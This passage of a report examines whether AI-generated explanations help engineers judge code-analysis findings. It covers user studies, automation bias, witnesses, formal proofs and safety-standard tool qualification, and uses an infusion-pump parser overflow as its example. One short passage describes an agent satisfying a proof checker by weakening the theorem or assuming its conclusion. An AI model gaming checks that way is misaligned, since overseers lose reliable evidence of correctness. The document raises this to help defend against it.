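The reply works for findings that someone later confirms, but it is much weaker when a team uses explanations to decide how far to trust the tool on other code. If a classifier gives sensible explanations for ten real overflows, the team may conclude that it recognises missing length checks. But if it relies on the word `memcpy`, it will miss the same defect in a hand-written copy loop, and only a faithful explanation would have revealed that reliance.

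Clean results are even harder to check, because there is no defect to confirm. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, Sonnet 5 classified a Linux kernel function as safe, and its explanation was that other code always calls the function with a valid pointer. Nothing in the code supplied showed this. For the pump, a similar explanation would be that every caller of `store_drug_name` checks the length first. An engineer can test that claim by reading the callers, whether or not it was the model's real reason, but a score of 0.31 with a few highlighted brackets contains no claim to test.

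## Do explanations help developers make better decisions?

When an agent reports the overflow in `store_drug_name`, an engineer has to decide whether the defect is real and how to repair it. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps by giving developers the same findings with and without one. They can then measure how many real defects the developers confirm, how many false alarms they reject, how many repairs are correct and how long the work takes.

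Many studies report developers' satisfaction and trust, but these are different outcomes from better decisions. In *Explainable AI for SE*, Tantithamthavorn, Cito and colleagues (2023) argue that a lack of explanations often makes developers distrust a tool, which slows its adoption. But more trust improves decisions only when the tool is right.

In the earlier example, the classifier reported 585 findings, of which 90 were real defects and 495 were false alarms. If explanations made every finding more convincing, engineers might accept 90% of the real defects instead of 70%, but also 40% of the false alarms instead of 20%.

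| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects confirmed, of 90 | 63 | 81 |
| False alarms accepted, of 495 | 99 | 198 |
| Correct decisions, of 585 | 459 (78%) | 378 (65%) |

A study that tested only real defects would report a clear success. The pump's manufacturer might accept more unnecessary repairs in exchange for fewer dismissed defects, since every real defect that an engineer dismisses stays in the pump. But unnecessary repairs take time and can introduce new defects, so the manufacturer needs both figures to decide.

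### Explanations of real vulnerabilities

The clearest evidence for explanations comes from Al Debeyan, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *How vulnerability explanations help software practitioners confirm and fix code vulnerabilities*. They surveyed 99 software practitioners and gave them coding exercises with code labelled "vulnerable". The explanations took four forms: the vulnerable lines, the type of vulnerability, a short text and a long text. For the parser, the short text might be "The sender controls the copy length, and nothing limits it to 64."

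Participants were better at confirming and fixing vulnerabilities with any of the four forms of explanation. They said they preferred the long text but performed best with the short one, so a team that chooses a tool based on its engineers' preferences could choose badly. The confirmation task used real vulnerabilities, so it does not show whether explanations also help people reject false alarms.

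Participants would also accept slightly lower precision and recall in return for richer explanations. For the pump, lower recall would be a poor trade, because developers get no explanation for a defect the tool misses.

*Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, by Mamede, Campos and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment that tested whether a better-organised report helps. Their tool, SECGen, has GPT-4o rewrite a warning from the static analyser CodeQL under fixed headings that cover what the defect is, where it is, why it matters, how an attacker could exploit it and how to repair it. The 25 participants each worked on three C programs that used a pointer to memory that was no longer valid. They had a SECGen report for one, a CodeQL report for another and an Amazon Q report for the third.

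Participants who repaired the code correctly took an estimated 211 seconds with SECGen's report and 316 with CodeQL's. They understood the vulnerability about equally well with either report. Unlike CodeQL, SECGen also suggested a patch, so the time saving may have come from the patch rather than the explanation. Participants also wrote more correct patches with SECGen. The paper's text attributes the difference to CodeQL users writing more patches that removed the vulnerability but changed the program's behaviour, whereas its table of results lists more patches that were simply incorrect.

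### Ratings and decisions

*Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFE, an add-on for the code editor IntelliJ IDEA. A static analyser finds vulnerabilities and GPT-4o explains them. Four security trainers rated the explanations, and 90% of their accuracy ratings were good or very good. But the researchers noticed that GPT-4o also explained false alarms as if they were real vulnerabilities. The study did not measure developers' decisions.

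Much of the same team measured decisions in two other experiments, one before the trainers' study and one after it. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, first showed 20 students and professionals screenshots from an early prototype and from Qodana, a conventional analyser. Participants rated the prototype's explanations 4.24 out of 6 and Qodana's 3.45, and 13 of the 20 preferred the prototype, but their verdicts were no better with it. Those who began with the prototype judged 52% of findings correctly with it and 56% with Qodana. For those who began with Qodana, the figures were 30% and 24%.

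In the second experiment, twenty-four participants used an older and a newer version of SAFE inside the editor to judge real and false findings in a Java web application. In the newer version, an agent must read the analyser's rule and the relevant code before it writes an explanation, and it cannot change the analyser's verdict. Both versions explain every finding, so the experiment compares two designs but does not test whether having an explanation is better than having none.

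| | Older version | Newer version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Correct repairs proposed | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Minutes per finding | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.21 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions were equivalent. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Only the usability score met that standard, so the improvement in repairs is promising but uncertain.

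The result for verdicts is weak evidence either way, because participants reached only 124 of the 240 planned decisions. A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂:

```
n ≈ 7.84 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

For 46% and 53%, n is about 800 if the decisions are independent. Johnson and colleagues likewise call their result uninformative and do not conclude that the versions are equally good.

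Trust rose by only 0.04 on a five-point scale. In interviews, participants said links to their own code made a finding easier to understand, but they based their trust on reading the code themselves. That is a good outcome for critical software, where an explanation should lead the engineer to the evidence. Of the 24 participants, 20 wanted the developer to make the final judgement.

*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) reports a similar gap with ordinary programming errors. Participants found Python error messages easier to read after a language model had rewritten them, but they did not fix significantly more errors, work significantly faster or need significantly fewer attempts.

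### Automation bias and wrong explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly, even when evidence against it is available. A fluent explanation can make this worse. An engineer can take seconds to read the claim that every caller of `store_drug_name` checks the length, but verifying it takes much longer. If the claim names real functions and uses the right technical terms, the engineer may feel that it has already been verified.

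*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that people may follow flawed output because its explanation fits what they already believe. A confusing explanation can also lead someone to reject a correct result.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) deliberately gave programmers wrong explanations. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Each of 86 Python programmers read ten short functions and judged whether an AI-written assertion about each function's result was correct. Half of the assertions were wrong. For example, one function returned the elements that two lists shared, without repeats. Its incorrect assertion looked plausible but raised an error if the first list contained a shared element twice.

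Some assertions had no explanation. Others had an explanation that was accurate, claimed more than the assertion checked, claimed less, or claimed more in some respects and less in others. In the pump's code, for example, the comment "the name fits into the buffer" would claim too much beside an assertion that only requires `len <= 255`. A one-byte length always meets that condition, so the assertion would never stop an overflow.

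Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 out of 5. Explanations did not improve judgements overall. Poor explanations reduced the odds of a correct judgement by 42% compared with accurate ones. For example, if participants judged 65% of assertions correctly with accurate explanations, they would judge about 52% correctly with poor ones. Poor explanations also raised confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. An engineer given a poor explanation is therefore more likely to be wrong than one given an accurate explanation, and may see less reason to ask a colleague.

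Mamede and colleagues' experiment also included wrong reports, because Amazon Q had misidentified the vulnerability in two of the three programs. No participant wrote a correct patch with any Amazon Q report. On the first program, only participants with some security experience noticed that Amazon Q's report was wrong. Four novices noticed such errors after working with the other two tools' reports. Mamede and colleagues suggest that these novices may have learned what to look for from the better reports, but say they need more data to confirm this.

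Wrong advice can also waste a lot of time. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared programmers who debugged with and without a language model. Some who used a model got stuck in "hallucination loops", following one piece of wrong advice after another with no prospect of fixing the bug.

Security teams face the same problem in vulnerability reports from outsiders. A clear, well-organised report used to be a sign that its writer understood the flaw. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes how language models have made that sign unreliable. It cites research by Kabir and colleagues in which readers consistently preferred AI-written explanations for their clarity, even when the explanations were wrong.

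### Experiments in code review

Reviewers make a broader decision because they must judge a whole change and notice problems that no tool has raised. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of explanations in this setting. Thirty-four participants reviewed nine proposed changes to a Python project, each with a GPT-4o recommendation to accept or reject it.

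| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67% | 3.41 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 89% | 3.77 |
| Recommendation, reasons and explanations attached to the code | 77% | 3.99 |

Participants scored significantly higher when the AI gave reasons for its recommendations than when it gave recommendations alone. But the recommendations always matched the project's real decisions, which counted as the right answers, so a participant could have scored 100% by following the AI without reading any code. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reasons improved participants' judgement or only made them more likely to follow the AI.

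Trust was highest with the most detailed explanations, but agreement was lower than with the reasons alone. The difference in agreement was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All the written comments that questioned the AI's reasoning came from participants who had seen the most detail. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail gives reviewers more to dispute. That lowered their scores here because the AI was always right, but it might help them when the AI is wrong. Because of an error in the random assignment, some of the differences may also come from which changes participants saw with which explanations.

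Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested reviewers with a less reliable assistant. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted problems. They wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they received a review that the researchers presented as AI-written and that named every planted problem.

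Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers' final reviews contained a median of 50%, the same as the reviews they wrote without help. If they had searched as well as they did without help, and the problems they found had been unrelated to the ones GPT-4 found, their reviews would have contained about 71%. But they concentrated on the places where GPT-4 had already commented. They reported more minor issues than they did without help, but the number of serious issues did not increase.

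The AI reviews did not save time either. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes without help and 56 minutes with GPT-4, though the difference was not statistically significant. Developers given a review that named every planted problem still took 57 minutes, partly because they had to read and check the comments. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has finished. An agent's comment on the pump's message parser would then be less likely to distract the reviewer from a mistake in the dosing code.

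Reports from companies are more positive but measure different things. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8% of an AI tool's comments as resolved, and most of those surveyed noticed a minor improvement in code quality. Someone dealt with each resolved comment, but the comment may still have been wrong. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred reviews that began with the AI's comments, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

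Automation bias can also let an error spread from one agent to the next. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that links a change to the wrong issue. If the developer accepts the link, later agents summarise the change incorrectly and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. A repair to the pump's parser could go to a display specialist for review because an agent linked it to a display requirement instead of REQ-17.

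### What different readers need

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues list as an open research question whether different groups need different explanations. They seem to, because each reader of the parser finding has different decisions to make.

| Reader | Decision | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How to repair the function | The faulty line, the cause and a possible repair |
| Security analyst | Which findings to handle first | Who can send the message, what an attack could achieve, and whether other findings have the same cause |
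| Safety assessor | Whether the evidence supports using the pump | What the tool checked, how often it errs on similar code, and how the team resolved its findings |
| Accident investigator | Why the defect reached the pump | The original output, the model version, and who accepted or dismissed the finding |

All 14 novice developers in Mamede and colleagues' study found the location, the suggested patch and the written explanation helpful, but only 21% found the CWE number helpful. All four experts valued the severity rating, compared with 57% of novices. Developers who use AI to write code also want to know about the tool itself. *Human, What Must I Tell You?* by Borg, Aasa and colleagues summarises nine workshops in which IBM developers asked what the AI was trained on, what its limits were and how its output would change with different input.

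An analyst's main difficulty is often the number of findings. Johnson and colleagues also held a workshop with 19 people from industry and research, where participants described getting hundreds of results with no clear place to start. The most experienced survey respondent trusted the explanations but rated the tool as rather not useful, because people often lack the motivation to start on a thousand findings. Grouping the findings and ranking them by risk might solve this problem, but explaining each one better would not.

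A safety assessor has to consider what the tool did not report. A clear explanation of the parser's overflow would not show whether the agent had opened the dosing code. The faithfulness of an explanation also matters more to an assessor than to a developer who can reproduce the crash.

An investigator needs the explanation that the engineer saw at the time. If a pump stops during an infusion and the records show that the engineer dismissed the parser finding, the agent could give a different explanation when asked again. The new explanation might be more accurate, but it would not show why the engineer dismissed the finding.

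### Students, short tasks and safety engineers

Most of the experiments used small pieces of unfamiliar code and gave participants little time.

| Study | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Al Debeyan and colleagues | Software practitioners | Coding exercises |
| Mamede and colleagues | 14 graduate students, 6 industry developers, 5 others | C programs of about 100 lines, 20–30 minutes each |
| Johnson and colleagues, 2026 editor experiment | 10 developers, 4 students, 10 others | Up to five findings in 15 minutes, twice |
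| Kaufman and Murali | Python programmers in various professions | Ten functions in 45–60 minutes |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 developers, 8 students and others | Nine changes in about 38 minutes |
| Tufano and colleagues | 28 working developers, 1 graduate student with industry experience | Programs of 75–528 lines, up to three reviews each |

Only the studies by Mamede and colleagues, Johnson and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues list participants' jobs. None lists a safety engineer, although some participants chose "other" or gave no answer. The remaining studies describe their participants more generally and do not report separate results for safety engineers. The experiments therefore do not directly measure how safety engineers respond to explanations.

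Some of the differences should make engineers on critical projects less likely to accept a wrong explanation. They know their own code, can take longer over a finding and are responsible for the result. Gao and colleagues' participants faced no consequences for approving a bad change. Of the 24 participants in Johnson and colleagues' editor experiment, 14 had never used a static analyser, so their difficulties may not be typical of analysts who use one every day. Mamede and colleagues cite earlier research in which students and professionals often behaved alike in self-contained tasks, but judging the parser's overflow in a real pump also requires knowledge of the parser's callers and the pump's hazards and hardware.

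Experience alone may not prevent automation bias. Tufano and colleagues' participants had been programming for 11.4 years on average and still focused on the places the AI had pointed out. Errors were also unusually common in some experiments. Half of Kaufman and Murali's assertions were wrong, while an engineer using a much more accurate tool might see one wrong finding in twenty. After nineteen correct explanations, the engineer may check the twentieth less carefully than the participants did.

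## When can a finding be checked instead of explained?

The 200-byte name that crashes the pump's message parser is a witness, meaning evidence that lets people confirm a particular finding without trusting the tool that produced it or knowing how the tool works. They have to trust whatever checks the witness instead, but that can be a small conventional program that engineers can read and test.

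### Certifying algorithms, proof-carrying code and translation validation

Computer scientists developed this idea for ordinary software, well before today's language models. A certifying algorithm returns evidence with every answer, and a much simpler program checks the evidence. Suppose the pump has two processors, and certain pairs of tasks must not share one. If the tasks can be split between the processors, the algorithm returns the split, and the checker goes through the conflicting pairs once to confirm that each pair is separated. If they cannot, the algorithm returns a ring with an odd number of tasks, each in conflict with the next. Alternating processors around the ring would put two neighbours on the same one, so no valid split exists. The checker needs only a few lines of code, even if the search is long and complicated.

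George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996. They tried it on packet filters, small programs that users load into an operating system to select network traffic. The supplier of a filter attaches a formal proof that it reads and writes only permitted memory, and the operating system checks the proof against the filter's actual instructions before running it. The check does not depend on who wrote the filter. If someone alters the filter in transit, it runs only if the proof still holds.

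Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed in 1998, applies the same approach to compilers. It checks each translation separately, after the compiler has produced it. Proving a compiler correct for every possible program takes a lot of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof for CompCert, a C compiler with such a proof. Nobody can prove that a large language model writes correct code for every request, so a team that uses one has to check each output.

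Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because if the model invents a step, the proof checker rejects the proof and the agent has to try again.

### Confirming and excluding a defect

In the task-splitting problem, both possible answers come with a short witness. For defects, only one of them does. Let W(m) mean that message m makes the program write outside the buffer:

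```
Defect:     there is a message m for which W(m) is true
No defect:  for every message m, W(m) is false
```

A single message that triggers a defect can show that the defect exists. Showing that the defect is absent requires an argument that covers every possible message, because even ten million tests without a crash leave all the other messages untested. A tool's report of "no defect found" is therefore an unverified claim unless a proof comes with it.

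Dismissing a reported overflow means claiming that no message can trigger it. If an engineer's tests fail to trigger the overflow, the report may be a false alarm, or the engineer may not have tried the right message. To show that it is a false alarm, the engineer needs something like a complete list of the function's callers, with the length check in each one.

### An oversized message for the original function

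To confirm the overflow, the engineer writes a short test that delivers the message in the same way as the hospital network:

```c
uint8_t msg[201];
msg[0] = 200;                            /* claimed length */
memset(msg + 1, 'A', 200);               /* a 200-byte name */
handle_network_message(msg, sizeof msg);
```

The engineer compiles the program with AddressSanitizer, a memory-error detector that comes with common C compilers. It surrounds each buffer with guard zones and checks memory accesses while the program runs. When `memcpy` reaches the guard zone after `name[63]`, the program stops and prints the line and the calls that led to it. Without the detector, a 65-byte name might overwrite a single unused byte and cause no visible failure.

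The test has to send its input through `handle_network_message`. If it called `store_drug_name` directly with a long name, it would crash even if every caller rejected long names, in which case no sender could cause that crash in the real pump. AddressSanitizer also misses some overflows. If `name` were one field of a larger record and the dose rate came right after it, AddressSanitizer would normally not detect a 65-byte name overflowing into the dose rate, because both fields belong to the same block of memory.

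The US defence research agency DARPA used witnesses of this kind to score its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final results it announced in August 2025. Automatic systems searched open-source programs in which DARPA had planted vulnerabilities. To get credit for finding one, a system had to submit more than a written account of the flaw. It had to supply an input that triggered an error detector when a supplied test program ran it. If the task concerned a recent change, the input had to trigger the error in the new version but not the old one. By DARPA's count, the finalists found 54 planted vulnerabilities and 18 real ones. Each input proved that an error existed on a path from the supplied test program, but not that an attacker could reach it in a finished product.

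A crash also does not show how serious a defect is. Claude Mythos Preview had rated all 1,752 of its assessed findings as high or critical, but according to Anthropic, reviewers confirmed that rating for only 62.4% of them.

### A proof for the corrected function

The repair adds one line:

```c
void store_drug_name(const uint8_t *msg)
{
    uint8_t name[64];
    uint8_t len = msg[0];
    if (len > 64) return;         /* the repair */
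    memcpy(name, msg + 1, len);
    show_on_display(name, len);
}
```

The claim is now that the function never writes past the 64 bytes of `name`. Since `memcpy` writes to positions 0 to `len` − 1, the proof has to establish this:

```
for every len from 0 to 255 and every position i:
    if len <= 64 and 0 <= i < len, then i <= 63
```

The program reaches the copy only if `len` is at most 64, so the highest position it writes to is 63, the last one in the buffer. An engineer could also test all 256 lengths, because the positions depend only on the length. Few programs are simple enough to test this way. If a program reads a file of just under 64 MB, for example, the number of possible files has more than 150 million digits.

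A program verifier treats `len` as an unknown instead of trying every value. It turns the code and the required property into a formula and uses a solver to search for a value that breaks the property. The repaired function has no such value. For the original function, the solver can return 65, and the engineer can build a test message from it. A failed proof can therefore provide a value that demonstrates a defect, but a proof may also fail only because the solver ran out of time.

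The proof covers only the property it states, that the function never writes past 64 bytes. The repaired function still does not check that `len` bytes arrived. If someone sends a single byte with the value 64, `memcpy` reads 64 bytes of whatever lies next to the message in memory, and the pump shows them on its display. To exclude this second defect, the team must prove that every caller passes a complete message, or give the function the message's size and add another check.

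### What recent projects proved

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a pipeline that applies proof to AI-written control software. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in a restricted style of Java. Conventional programs then extract a state machine from it, meaning a list of operating modes and the transitions between them, and generate input for three verifiers:

- Dafny checks conditions that must hold before and after each transition.
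- FDR4 searches the state machine for deadlocks, where the controller can no longer respond to any event, and for endless series of internal steps.
- Isabelle, a proof assistant, checks that every mode has a possible next step and that certain conditions always hold.

The pipeline turns each failure into an instruction for Claude's next attempt. Wei and colleagues tried it on controllers of 221 to 618 lines of Java for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. All 15 runs passed all three verifiers within three attempts. None of 30 single attempts without feedback passed, but 11 of them did not compile, so the comparison overstates what the verifiers contributed. In a better test, Claude received only the errors from compiling the code and extracting the model, and each of the 15 results failed at least one verifier.

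These proofs do not fully establish that the controllers are correct. FDR4 has to enumerate the possible states, so the researchers limited its yes-or-no variables to the values 0 and 1. The pipeline generates Dafny's conditions from the Java code, so a wrong distance threshold in the code can reappear in the condition that should expose it. All three verifiers examine translations of the Java, and nobody has proved that the translations preserve its meaning. Wei and colleagues describe the results as evidence for an engineer to review.

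FORGE also shows why a failed proof is weaker evidence of a defect than a crash is. At first, the chemical-leak robot's final mode had no further steps. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this, but the Isabelle proof failed. The pipeline then prompted Claude to add an idle step, even though the original behaviour had been harmless in the Java program.

The proofs by Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests. Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. The researchers replaced "no crash on the inputs tried" with "no crash on any input under 64 MB". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states that, for 239 entry points in the 123 libraries, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed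 assertion. The result holds for single-threaded programs on RISC-V, an open processor design, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory.

Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them with its kernel, the part that accepts or rejects each step. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that they run to about 180 million lines. The 2009 proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, while Anthropic's project took a few weeks. Nobody will read all of Claude's proofs, but a reviewer needs to read only the statements that they prove.

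Trying to prove that the libraries had no such errors also exposed hundreds that fuzzing had missed. According to OpenNET, one was a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. Claude repaired some of the code before proving it, so those proofs do not cover older copies in existing products. The proofs also exclude errors caused by multiple threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware. If the pump has an Arm processor, its machine code differs from the RISC-V code in the proof, so its manufacturer could not simply adopt the result.

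Security auditors can use proofs in a similar way when they find nothing wrong with the code. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes an audit of the Miden VM, a system that can prove cryptographically that it ran a program correctly. AI agents spent six months building analysis tools and a mathematical model of the system, and produced 95 machine-checked proofs about a large part of the VM's core library. The client learns far more from these proofs than from an empty list of bugs.

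### What the team still has to trust

Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things and that verified systems can still have bugs. Such bugs lie in what the proof assumes.

The team needs grounds for relying on its proof checker, and the purpose of tool qualification is to provide them. Rocq, Lean and Isabelle pass every proof through a small kernel, while Dafny relies on Z3, a large solver in which a bug could let a false claim through.

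An agent can also satisfy a sound checker by proving the wrong thing, for example by weakening the theorem or adding the conclusion as an assumption. *Updates* (2026), a post about AI-written Lean proofs, recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and using the programs SafeVerify and Comparator to check each finished proof against them.

If the proof concerns the C source code, the team also has to trust the compiler that turns it into the pump's machine code. A proof about the machine code itself removes the need for that trust. Anthropic and Theorem worked at that level, and so do the security firms Zellic and V12. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole Linux program, including its standard library, on the x86 processors common in PCs and servers. Such a proof still depends on an accurate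 model of the processor.

Software that runs alongside the verified program can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof had covered only zlib.

Some projects list their assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation does this for its proofs about SP1, another system that produces cryptographic proofs of a program's execution. Its list includes the RISC-V model, the tools that convert code and model into Lean, the theorem statements and any axioms. A reader can check such a list against the product. For the pump, a 64 MB limit is harmless for drug names, which cannot exceed 255 bytes, but it might exclude a large software update.

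### Who writes the specification?

The specification is the statement that the proof establishes. A weak one is easy to satisfy. This version of the parser provably never writes past 64 bytes:

```c
void store_drug_name(const uint8_t *msg) { return; }
```

It also never displays a drug name. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes an automatic test for part of this problem in Dafny programs. A function passes only if at least one of its stated guarantees refers to a definition in a separate specification. The test catches proofs with no link to the specification, but a function still passes if the definition it refers to is always true. FORGE had a related fault. Its original templates generated some conditions that were just the word "true", so Claude's first attempt could have passed without proving anything. Wei and colleagues strengthened the templates and added an audit for the two most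 obvious cases.

If a model writes both the code and the specification, the same misreading of a requirement can appear in both. REQ-17 requires the pump to reject names longer than 64 bytes. Suppose the model instead writes code that cuts them to 64 bytes, and a specification that calls for this. The proof succeeds, but two products whose names differ only in the strength at the end may look identical on the display. The verifier cannot detect the error because it compares the code only with the specification, not with REQ-17.

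A specification can also be too strict. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for code that comes with proofs, includes a model-written condition that requires a number k to be smaller than the count of distinct values in a list, although k is allowed to equal that count. If the pump's specification similarly assumed `len < 64`, the proof would not cover a valid 64-byte name.

One remedy is to take the specification from something that existed before the model started work. Anthropic and Theorem used the expectations in existing fuzz tests. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib matches RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a program that reads Rocq code and generates a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. This method resembles translation validation and has the same limit, because a faithful translation keeps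 the defects of the original.

People can also write the specification in small pieces. In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability* (Berzack and Katz, 2025), developers described each rule of the board game Connect4 as a separate scenario. A language model turned each scenario into code, and the developers reviewed the code before adding the next scenario. The finished program beat three other Connect4 programs, but the proof that it always wins covers only games that begin with certain fixed sequences of moves.

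Toolmakers now sell this combination for critical software. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (November 2026) promotes GNAT Foundry, which pairs AI-written code with proofs in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The product's slogan is that it "proves every line". A tool can prove a line only against a stated property, so a buyer needs to know who stated that property.

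Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this, but the parser example supports their claim. Its proof takes three lines, while deciding what should happen to a long name requires someone who understands how nurses read the display. The team can test the specification by trying to prove that deliberately wrong versions of the function meet it, such as one that does nothing and one that shortens long names. If either proof succeeds, the specification is too weak.

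### Findings without a practical witness

The repaired function may still have a defect that neither AddressSanitizer nor the proof can reveal. When it receives a long name, the function returns without updating the display, which may keep showing the previous drug. This is a logic bug, because it breaks an implicit rule about how the software should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers compared four ways of using language models to find these bugs and found that the simplest worked best.

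A logic bug can gain a witness once someone writes the rule down. If the team specifies that the display must show no drug name after a rejected message, a single test message is enough to confirm the bug. Other findings stay a matter of judgement:

| Finding | Example in the pump | Why a witness does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Design weakness | The pump accepts drug names from any computer on the hospital network | The program does what its design requires |
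| Unclear requirement | REQ-17 does not state whether the pump should sound an alarm after rejecting a name | People first have to agree on what the requirement means |
| Missing requirement | Nobody specified what happens if two names arrive at once | There is no statement to test or prove |
| Poor maintainability | One function both parses the message and updates the display | The claim concerns the effort of future changes |

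An engineer can demonstrate the design weakness by sending a name from a laptop, but that does not show whether the hospital should accept the risk. For findings like these, the engineer has to rely mostly on the tool's explanation.

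## What do safety standards require before a tool's output can be relied on?

No project can check every result from its compiler, test software and analysers by hand. Safety standards therefore include tool qualification, the process that lets a project rely on a tool's output without fully checking it by other means. Under DO-178C, a qualified tool must provide at least as much confidence as the work it removes, reduces or automates, as the test-tool supplier LDRA explains in *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

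A tool error can introduce a fault into the product or leave an existing one undetected, as Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues note in *ISO 26262*. The standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment all distinguish these two cases, but they classify tools differently. The infusion pump's software falls under IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software. To compare the other three schemes, suppose that the same message parser also runs in an aircraft, a car and an industrial controller.

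### Aircraft: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C assigns safety-relevant software a level from A to D based on the harm its failure could cause, with A the most serious. Its companion, DO-330, covers tools. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts both documents as one way, but not the only way, to comply with its rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

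A project has to qualify a tool if the tool removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). This is an informal paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two organisations that publish the standards. A compiler could insert an error, but the paper explains that aircraft projects normally use an unqualified one because they test the compiled program anyway.

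Three criteria describe what a tool error could do:

- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, such as a code generator, so that it could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that checks something and could miss an error, if the team also uses its result to drop or reduce other steps.
- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could miss an error, if the team relies on it only for the check it performs.

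*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) gives an example of criterion 3: a program that checks source code against a coding standard. The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and other steps are dropped | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
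|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool has to meet 76 objectives at TQL-1 but only 14 at TQL-5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. Most tools are at TQL-5, which requires no evidence of how the developer built the tool. The Forum calls this "a full black box approach".

### Cars: ISO 26262-8

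Clause 11 of ISO 26262-8 uses two questions to classify a tool. Tool impact is whether a tool error could insert a fault into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. Tool error detection is how confident the project can be that it would prevent or notice the error. The answers give a tool confidence level, or TCL, which the software company itemis sets out as follows:

| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence in preventing or noticing the error | Result |
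|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | TCL 1, no qualification |
| Yes | High | TCL 1, no qualification |
| Yes | Medium | TCL 2, qualification |
| Yes | Low | TCL 3, qualification with the most rigour |

Despite its name, a higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that the project needs more evidence, not that it has more confidence in the tool. Siemens points out that the level depends on how the project uses the tool, so a supplier can't determine it alone. Arm lists TCL 3 as typical for a compiler toolchain, TCL 2 for a debugger and TCL 1 for a text editor. An aircraft project could use the same compiler without qualifying it, because the project tests the compiled program.

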